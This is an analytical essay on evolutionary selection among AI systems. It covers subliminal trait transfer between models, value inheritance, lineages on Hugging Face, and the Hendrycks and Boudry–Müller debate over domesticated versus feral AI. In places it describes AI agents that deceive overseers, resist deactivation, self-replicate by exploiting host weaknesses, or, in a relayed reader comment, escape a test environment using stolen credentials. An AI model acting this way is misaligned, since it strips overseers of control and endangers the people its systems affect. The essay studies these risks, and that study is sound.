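Parents passed a prompt to their offspring, the language model supplied the variation, and selection happened through bankruptcy. Nobody judged individual prompts, but people wrote the payment rule and the copying software, so this is still a mild form of domesticated selection. Real customers would probably notice if an arithmetic service was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues are more concerned about work that nobody checks, where a pressure to save tokens could reduce quality without anyone intending it.

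### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the student said "owl" much more often than a control student did. In other experiments the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and some teachers passed on harmful tendencies.

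The student inherits its teacher's tendency, and these tendencies vary because the researchers give different ones to different teachers. The researchers also decide which student learns from which teacher, so the experiment involves heredity but no selection.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment and extended it to new traits and models. The effect was sometimes enormous. One model named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. The same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after learning from teachers that loved them, however, and another, Ministral 8B, hardly responded to any of the training.

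In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on how researchers train the student. To save computation, LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They found that the effect was strongest when this addition was neither very small nor very large, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only about 13% when the prompt was blank.

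In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did produce subliminal learning when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model. So it is too strong to call the effect an artifact in general, though Nief and colleagues are right that it is fragile.

Cloud and colleagues thought that a teacher model could pass traits to a student only if both started from the same base model. If they share starting weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, which can change its answers to unrelated questions. Most of their attempts to pass traits between models with different starting weights failed.

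Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what teacher and student had in common. When both used the same base model, 97% of students named the teacher's animal more readily than any control student did, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and received their training data in a different order, only 19% did, and the typical gain among those was 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much more common and much stronger with one. Ordinary prose may carry biases between different models more easily. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites work in which a set of concise answers passed biases from one family of models to another.

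Sperber's test of copying is whether the information behind a resemblance came from what someone observed. In these experiments, a student tends to favour the same animal as its teacher, such as eagles or wolves, so the choice of animal comes from the teacher. But what the student can say about that animal was already in the base model. Sperber's star is similar, because only the choice of shape comes from the drawing.

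It is less clear how the numbers transmit the choice. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that used each number about as often as the teacher did. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in one family of models, and between 5% and 36% in another. So the frequency with which a teacher uses each number can transmit much of the trait, but van der Weijden and colleagues found that a simple statistical test could barely distinguish the numbers of a teacher that prefers pandas from ordinary ones.

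These studies all stop after one generation, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) continues for ten. Vo and colleagues trained three teacher models to mention owls in every answer about animals, then trained each later model on numbers generated by its predecessor. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 56% in the first generation of students and to 21% in the tenth. The base model, without the owl training, never mentioned them in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues chose two of the teachers because unusually many of their outputs passed the filter, so other lineages might lose the trait sooner.

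Every student in these lineages began as a fresh copy of the base model, so it inherited nearly all its abilities from that model and only the owl trait from its predecessor. Anyone tracing a student's ancestry would therefore have to specify which trait they meant, as with the converts in the earlier example of ten people.

The trait could also be present without showing. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the base model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. Adding a tenth-generation model's difference to the base model's activity made the base model mention owls, even without the prompt. Someone who tested these models only without the prompt would have seen no mention of owls, so they could not have selected against the trait.

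## What AI systems in use inherit from people and from one another

In the third step of his argument, Hanson claims in the Overcoming Bias post that AI systems already in use inherit nearly all the human culture they can. This is hard to refute, because anything a model fails to pick up might be something it could not yet inherit.

The claim is easier to test if one separates the knowledge, patterns of behaviour and values that a model might take from people. Knowledge includes facts, such as what people in Jordan tend to believe about religion. Patterns of behaviour include habits such as apologising after a mistake. Values guide choices, so they should affect what a system does as well as what it says.

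### What each stage of training contributes

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, mostly written by people. In post-training, developers train the model further so that it answers questions helpfully and refuses dangerous requests.

Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and probably many of its habits. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one, the Assistant. As evidence, they note that AI assistants often appear to express frustration when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. If this theory is right, a model learns the habits of cruel characters as well as kind ones, and developers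 have a lot of influence over which habits users see.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four fairly small models through post-training to find out when models acquire the opinions they express. At many points along the way, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

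Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This quickly changed the models' stances, and the direction depended on the examples. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and the chatbot GPT-3.5, made a model from Meta's Llama family 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration. Most of that change came in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written answers to everyday instructions, hardly increased neutral answers but raised supportive ones by 15 points.

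The next stage was preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this usually does little to change a model's values, because the two answers in standard datasets tend to take similar stances. Their results are a bit more mixed, since one method raised support on climate questions by 27 points. When they built pairs with contrasting stances, preference optimisation could reshape the models' opinions.

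That study leaves pretraining aside, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that its influence can last. Reward models score answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama favoured what psychologists call agency, which includes ambition and competence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured communion, which includes warmth and close relationships. The difference remained even when the reward models learned from the same preference data, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained models.

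Later training can also weaken a value. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training models to be generally helpful weakened the compassion for animals they had acquired in earlier training, while training them to write code preserved it. Whether the models kept the value therefore depended on what developers trained them to do next, which fits poorly with the idea that AI systems inherit whatever they can.

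### Whose culture?

People in different countries disagree about religion, obedience and the role of women, though Hanson writes of "our culture". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on five GPT models, whose answers to values surveys resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to those of that country's people in 71–81% of cases, but did not remove the bias.

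Models also used to make other countries look alike. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that their descriptions of different countries were all close to the middle of nearly every scale. More recent models do better, according to Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how the people of 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. They then placed the estimates and the real answers on a map with two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression, which includes tolerance and political participation.

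When the prompt named a country, the models' estimates were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. Guessing the centre of the map every time would give an average error of 0.40 units. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models did worse than that, with estimates 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions, so their estimates for people in general were not simply an average of these countries.

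The models' knowledge was also uneven and somewhat out of date. The average error was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia. The survey that best matched a model's estimates for a country was typically 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only about 45–68% of the movement.

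Estimating what Iranians would say tests a model's knowledge, and a model could do it perfectly without sharing any of their values. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, show how large the difference between knowing a population's values and sharing them can be. They put 101 survey questions to four models in several ways and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries, collecting 21,008 responses. In the table, 0 would be a perfect match and 1 the largest possible gap. Some gap was unavoidable because each model gave one answer per question, while a population gives a range of answers.

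| Model | Default answer in English | Told that the user is from the country | Answering as a person from the country | Predicting what a person from the country would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 came much closer to people's real answers when it was asked to predict them than when it was only told where the user lived. So it had information about those people's values that its ordinary answers did not reflect. Asking the questions in the local language without naming a country made the answers of three of the four models slightly less like those of the language's speakers. Predictions improved most on subjects such as religion and gender roles, while answers about trust in institutions and attitudes to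 democracy remained hard to predict.

Hanson's claim therefore fits knowledge better than values. A model can learn that some people think religion should guide the law and others don't, but it can't consistently act on both views. The values it expresses by default must be a selection from human culture, and the evidence suggests that both the choice of pretraining data and the developers' later training affect that selection.

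### Why matching answers are weak evidence of shared values

A model that gives the same survey answers as a typical Canadian might still not have a typical Canadian's values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind such surveys of models: that the results reflect the model more than the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They found serious problems with this way of measuring values. An answer that changes when the question's format changes slightly is a poor guide to what the model would do when something is at stake.

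The same answer can also come from different processes. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that people form judgements through physical experience, with real consequences for themselves, while language models rely mainly on patterns in text. A person and a model might therefore agree on familiar questions but disagree on new ones. *Value Entanglement* (2026) offers a possible example. In some models, the internal representation of moral goodness overlaps with those of good grammar and economic value, and this overlap already exists after pretraining. Such a model might label theft as wrong, as most people would, but rate a well-written excuse for it too favourably.

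None of this shows that models lack values, since people's survey answers are also an imperfect guide to their behaviour. A better test would be whether a model makes the same choice under many different wordings, including when that choice slows its progress on a task.

### Two million models and their parents

AI systems also inherit from one another. The best large-scale record comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models there for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Many are fine-tuned, meaning that a developer took an existing model and trained it a little further. The developer can record the parent model in a tag on the new model's page, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees.

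One tree begins with a language model from IBM's Granite family and has 146 descendants over five generations. Of the model's 18 direct children, 13 are compressed versions and five are fine-tuned. Only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some other lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models by comparing the descriptive data attached to each one, such as its licence, languages and intended task. Fine-tuned models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. At least for this descriptive data, there is heredity in the sense that selection theory requires. They did not compare the models' weights or behaviour, so the study can't show whether abilities or values are also inherited.

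Siblings turned out to be more alike than parents and children, which is the reverse of what random mutation would produce. If each child randomly changed one label in ten, it would share 90% of its labels with its parent but only about 81% with a sibling. On Hugging Face, the children of a model tend to change in the same ways. The study found three main trends besides changes of task:

- **Licences became looser.** About 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one, even where the original terms may have forbidden it.
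- **Languages narrowed towards English.** Base models often list many languages, while their descendants tend to list one or a few.
- **Documentation shrank.** A child's description was about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of descendants had descriptions that mentioned automatic generation.

Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as responses to pressures from the market and from developers' habits. Most of the evidence, however, concerns differences between parent and child models, which belong in the Price equation's transmission term rather than its selection term. Showing selection would require evidence that models with loose licences or English labels left more descendants than others. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from shared software that fills in the same text for everyone, much as cultural attraction makes people's drawings of a star look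 alike.

### Merging and distillation

A fine-tuned model has one obvious parent, because it starts as a copy of that parent's weights. Developers can also merge two or more models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them. Laufer and colleagues liken this to sexual reproduction. They found merging much rarer than fine-tuning and left it out of their comparisons, since a model with more than one parent doesn't fit on a simple tree.

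Distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher's answers, passes on traits without passing on weights. For example, the Llama model trained on WildChat inherited its weights from Meta's base model, but Bhatia and colleagues think it probably got its neutrality from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Its general abilities and its stance on immigration would then have different parents, like the traits of the converts in the example of ten people. WildChat and Alpaca both contain machine-written answers, but training on them shifted the model in different directions, so what a student inherits also depends on which of a teacher's answers it sees.

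Family trees based on tags can easily miss this second kind of parent. The WildChat model would appear in the Llama family with no link to GPT-3.5. Two families that look separate may therefore resemble each other because both learned from the same chatbot. The experiments on subliminal learning also showed that data can pass on a trait without mentioning it.

### When people learn from machines

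Inheritance can also run from machines to people. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine Culture*, argue that AI is changing all three parts of cultural evolution:

- **Variation.** AI systems produce ideas that people had not thought of. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would make one time in 10,000.
- **Transmission.** Chatbots teach people and summarise what others have written. They might help preserve endangered languages, but they could also erode cultures that appear only rarely in their training data.
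- **Selection.** Recommendation systems influence which songs, posts and people users come across. People in turn select among machines, by rating their answers and by choosing which products to use.

Han and colleagues add that these processes form a loop, because the models that people favour go on to influence large numbers of people.

Go is an unusually well-measured case. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to compare each move with the best alternative it could find. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply once AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol and other strong programs had appeared.

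Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, a move that left the known sequences scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points.

Memorising the programs' moves explains at most part of the improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point nearly every game has reached a position that no earlier game contained. The players seem to have learned something more general, or to have become more willing to experiment.

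The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, so other changes in the game could have contributed. KataGo may also overrate moves in the style of similar programs. But the timing of the improvement, after decades with little change, makes the programs the most likely cause.

Go also provides a difficult case for Hanson. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered many human strategies and then surpassed them. People gave it the rules of Go and designed its learning process, but gave it none of their strategies. Its developers could have trained it on human games, as they had AlphaGo, but chose not to.

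Language models start with far more human culture than AlphaGo Zero did, but developers now also train them by trial and error. A reader commenting on *the persona selection model* suggested that, as developers devote more computing to this training, it could distort the character a model learned from human writing. If so, advanced systems might keep most of their human knowledge while their habits and values became less human.

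### Lineages that need people

Current AI systems depend on people to reproduce, much as Hanson's novels do. Developers choose which models to train further, companies build the chips and data centres, and customers pay for them. Like the bicycles in Hodgson and Knudsen's example, model files left on a disk will not produce more models.

AI systems also depend on people for data. When models train repeatedly on machine-generated text, their output can narrow to a few common patterns, a problem called model collapse. Brinkmann and colleagues think human contributions may be crucial to preventing this, though they also think machines could probably find ways to maintain diversity by themselves.

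AI systems can form lineages while depending on people, just as wheat does while depending on farmers. But this dependence means that selection among AI systems is still mostly domestication, in which people decide which variants reproduce. A trait can therefore spread because people like it, whether or not it is good for them. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to repeat users' views back to them, and suggest that human feedback may favour models that please people.

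Dependence also counts both for and against AI systems in Hanson's ranking of the descendants most worth indulging. He gives more weight to descendants that need support, which favours today's systems. He also gives more weight to those likely to spread in many possible futures, which counts against systems that could not outlast their chip factories and customers. An AI lineage that could secure its own hardware, electricity and data would do much better on the second criterion, but it would no longer need people's support.

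## Models and forecasts of selection among AI systems

Companies and armies choose which AI systems to copy, but they choose under pressure from rivals. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued that under this pressure the most influential AI systems will be selfish, even if nobody sets out to build a selfish one. Philosophers, biologists and a neuroscientist have since joined the debate. They mostly agree about what uncontrolled evolution would do but disagree about how close it is.

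### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks argues from the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. He supports the second premise by checking AI systems against Lewontin's three conditions.

Hendrycks expects variation because a bank, an army and a household will want different things from AI, and each can adapt a general model to its own needs. Groups of varied systems also tend to make better decisions than a single system. People might add useful variety at first, but Hendrycks thinks that once AI systems are better than people at everything, adding people would help no more than adding toddlers to a jury.

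He calls heredity "retention". Developers can copy an old system's code, train a new system on its output, or reuse data and designs that worked before, and he thinks any resulting similarity is enough. This condition is too weak, because if every company trained on the same data, all their systems would be alike, but none would resemble its own parent more than it resembled the others. The family trees on Hugging Face suggest that AI systems do resemble their own parents more closely, at least in features such as licences and languages.

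The remaining condition is that some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer because it was slow and couldn't display many newer websites, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as its main rival, Google Chrome. AI systems may likewise spread because they are useful or merely appear to be.

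In this argument, an organism is "selfish" if it tends to increase the chance that its own information spreads, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so the tendency to kill cubs spreads without any lion intending to spread its genes. In the same sense, an AI system that takes over someone's job may be behaving selfishly without any motive.

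The word "often" matters here because a spelling checker that people copy for its usefulness also increases the chance that its own information spreads, yet nobody needs to fear it. Hendrycks therefore needs a further reason to expect that selection will favor harmful traits.

He argues that competition would drive this selection. In a scenario he calls speculative, companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper and faster than staff. After months without a serious error, they stop checking the results, and companies that keep checking fall behind. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, the rival's agent can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. It therefore tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. Agents that persuade their overseers never to deactivate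 them, or that become essential to a power grid, stay in use longer. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, since less restrained systems would outcompete its own. The process could also be very fast, because an AI generation might last minutes, while a human generation lasts decades.

Hendrycks grants that unprecedented coordination could stop the competition. Of the two agents he compares, the one willing to break the law may earn less on average if courts impose large enough fines or customers leave after a scandal. Whether selfish agents have an advantage depends on what people reward when they choose between systems.

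### Developers as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover all selection, including dog breeding, but Hendrycks's examples of selfishness come from blind selection, which nobody guides. Hendrycks sets the difference aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

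Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from having puppies. Aggression that might raise a wolf's fitness therefore lowers a dog's, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient. Developers likewise have reason to discard AI systems that disobey or deceive them.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. Both philosophers stress that domesticated populations can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, for example, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

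Not all biologists accept this test. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control alone, and that no earlier definition reliably separates them from other species. If they are right, it is still worth asking who controls AI reproduction, but the history of animal domestication is weaker evidence that such control produces docility.

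A competitive market might also push developers to select for traits they don't want. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Passengers preferred safe airlines, regulators set standards, and lapses could be expensive. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious failures in Pan Am's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to lower its safety standards.

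They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than either. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, but AI has so many uses that nobody can list all its possible failures. Deep-learning systems are also opaque even to their developers. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders worked for most of history without understanding genes, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer may be unable to recall a program that other people have already copied, whereas a farmer can stop planting a bad potato.

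An AI system might also survive selection by pretending to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with this plan must already be selfish, so the plan can't explain where its selfishness came from. Selection could explain the selfishness only if deception built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

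Boudry and Friederich do concede that AI systems could be expected to seek dominance and resist shutdown, much as Hendrycks predicts, if they reproduced without supervision and competed for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich doubt that such evolution would have to be blind, since intelligent systems might plan their own successors. That possibility is not very reassuring, because the systems need not plan with human interests in mind.

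### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a more worried view in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) introduces Müller as a specialist in virus evolution, Steels as an AI researcher and Szathmáry as a theoretical biologist who co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Their paper is about "evolvable AI", which its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. These correspond closely to domesticated and feral selection.

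Tierra is one of their examples of an ecosystem, though a sealed one. They think some current methods, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, are getting closer to ecosystems. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that these methods are still breeding, because people choose the benchmarks.

Evolvable AI could change much faster than organisms do. According to a release about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, such systems could pass on acquired improvements and design new ones instead of relying on lucky mutations. They might also borrow from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from other kinds of bacteria. A language model might predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that supplies them. Boudry and Friederich conclude instead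 that borrowing tangles lineages and so makes the process less Darwinian. Both points can be true, since a process can be a poor example of Darwinian evolution and still produce rapid change.

Müller and his co-authors also object that the comparison with breeding presumes centralised control. They argue that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), so many users, hobbyists and competitors affect which versions spread. Boudry answers that most domestication was also decentralised. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking about it, and because they wanted different things, they produced many kinds of dog.

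He is right that having many selectors is different from having none. But variety is less reassuring if a single dangerous lineage is enough to cause a disaster. If a thousand developers each have an independent 0.1% chance of producing a system that can spread by itself, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Selection can also change direction after a system leaves its developer. A company might select for docility, while social media platforms select for content that keeps people scrolling and criminals select for skill at hacking. Boudry doesn't dispute this, but compares such systems to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He sees no need to call the systems selfish, because the harm comes from what people want. His comparison helps to identify who is responsible for the harm, but doesn't reduce it.

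The objection about intelligence is harder to answer. Breeding maize for bigger stalks and cows for better milk didn't make either harder to control. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control other species largely because they have more of it. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. In his view, a drive for dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

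Ability and motive are different, but a chess program can only move pieces, so its obedience is weak evidence of how an agent that can write software and use the internet would behave. The objection also doesn't require a drive for dominance, because greater ability could make an AI system with a badly chosen goal harder to stop.

Müller and colleagues add that attempts to eradicate feral AI could make it hardier, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Suppose that each sweep of a network removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half the copies of a rare variant, and that the survivors then multiply at equal rates. If the variant starts as one copy in 10,000, it makes up about 93% of the population after three sweeps. Boudry agrees that eradication would be very hard, and he thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses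 and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that people would have well-behaved AI systems to help them. His prediction is plausible if defenders have time to adapt, but past computer viruses were far less capable than the AI systems that worry his opponents.

### The letters of July 2026

Boudry condensed his case into a letter, "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat". PNAS published it in July 2026 with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote the paper. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they note that he shares their view of uncontrolled evolution but thinks they overstate how near it is.

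They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. This goes further than the declaration, which covers only cost-effective measures.

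Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution can itself do harm. He blames opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that supplies vitamin A, for many cases of blindness. He accepts that catastrophic risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the practical gap between the two sides is fairly small. But Müller and his co-authors go further, calling for central control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", which would seem to rule out open-weight models.

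Their reply also defends the claim that breeding can go wrong. People can judge complex AI systems only by how they behave, and limited testing can miss rare failures. For example, a system that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If people then use it for ten million tasks, they should expect about a hundred disasters. Boudry correctly responds that breeders always judged animals by appearance and behaviour. However, one badly bred dog could not do as much damage as one bad decision by a system that runs a power grid.

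The two sides disagree most about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive AI systems would gain leverage over people, which could help them acquire new abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Boudry thinks that today's language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories in the style of the human texts they learned from. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't intend to deceive either, but moths with better markings leave more offspring. He sees no such feedback in language models, because a model's propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives.

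Developers train models on people's ratings, and customers keep using the products they like. If raters prefer a flattering but false answer to an honest one, the tendency to give such answers can spread to later models. Whether it does depends on how often raters notice that the answers are false.

### Copying without permission

Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments as evidence that the danger is near. In some, AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and in others they copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. Müller and colleagues accept that these abilities did not result from evolution, but say that the abilities make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

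A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and argues that it erased the line between domesticated and feral AI. The reader describes stolen credentials and a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. That would be a serious loss of control, but it isn't evidence of evolution, because nothing in the comment points to heritable variation.

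Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to check for it. In another letter to the journal, they ask regulators to assess whole systems, including the software around a model, for five properties:

- The system can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- Some process produces new variants, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
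- Rewards, benchmarks, sales or success at avoiding controls cause some variants to spread more than others.
- The system has access to outside resources, such as a web browser or rented computers.

A system may have some of these properties without being able to evolve in the wild. Tierra's programs evolved but could not reach anything outside their simulated computer. Many AI agents can access the internet but do not reproduce.

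### Harris's tree of programs

So far, both sides have relied heavily on comparisons with animals and microbes. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, built a mathematical model of AI systems that design their own successors.

Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so a population can drift back to where it was. But a program that designs its own successor might produce one that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents evolution as an infinite tree. Each point is a program, and the branches below it lead to the programs it might design. A lineage can only move down the tree, so it never returns to an earlier program.

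The outcome in Harris's model depends on how likely a program is to design each of its possible successors and on the program's fitness, meaning how much computing people allocate to its descendants. The design probabilities vary with the program and are outside human control, but people set the fitness values, so Harris is modelling domesticated selection.

Fitness does not have to rise in such a tree. In the simplest case, each program designs exactly one successor, which is a little worse than itself. Fitness then falls forever, because there is no better lineage for selection to favour.

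When there are several lineages, the long-run winner is the one with the highest lineage exponent, written g:

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

Here Z(s) is the size of a lineage after s generations, if it begins with one unit of a single program. The lineage's size is multiplied in each generation by the average fitness of its members. Taking the s-th root of Z(s) therefore gives a typical growth factor per generation, and g is the value this factor settles on in the long run. (In some trees it never settles, and Harris uses upper and lower limits instead.)

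A lineage can start with lower fitness than its rival and still take over. Suppose people run 100 copies each of two programs, A and B. A has a fitness of 4, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. B has a fitness of only 1, but it is good at designing programs that are themselves good designers. In every later generation, half the programs in B's lineage have a fitness of 6 and half have a fitness of 0, so the lineage's average fitness is 3.

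| Generation | A's lineage | B's lineage | B's share of the total | Average fitness of the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 20% | 2.20 |
| 2 | 800 | 300 | 27% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 900 | 36% | 2.36 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 2,700 | 46% | 2.46 |
| 5 | 6,400 | 8,100 | 56% | 2.56 |
| 10 | 204,800 | 1,968,300 | 91% | 2.91 |

B's lineage is smaller for four generations and then overtakes A's. A's lineage exponent is 2 and B's is 3, because the fitness of the original programs affects only one generation and matters less and less as the lineages grow. Average fitness also falls at first, even though selection operates throughout. A developer who deleted the smaller lineage after three generations would delete B's, which would later have become the larger one.

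Harris proves that a program's descendants can never have a higher lineage exponent than the program itself, because a descendant's lineage is part of its ancestor's and so cannot outgrow it in the long run. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

### When fitness does rise

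Harris found that average fitness will approach the highest level the programs can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further locked copies. He calls the second condition η-locking.

Suppose a program has a fitness of 4, and each program designs successors half as fit as itself. Without locking, fitness falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5. Now suppose a tenth of every program's offspring are locked copies. The locked copies of the original program make up 10% of the population in the next generation, then 18%, 45% and 80%. The unlocked programs continue to get worse, but they are soon outnumbered.

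Under a weaker condition, where every program has a fixed chance of producing some successor at least as good as itself, average fitness can keep moving up and down forever. Locking also fails to remove poor programs if fitness has no upper limit, because each new record-breaking program can outgrow all the locked copies made so far, and a large share of its offspring may be useless.

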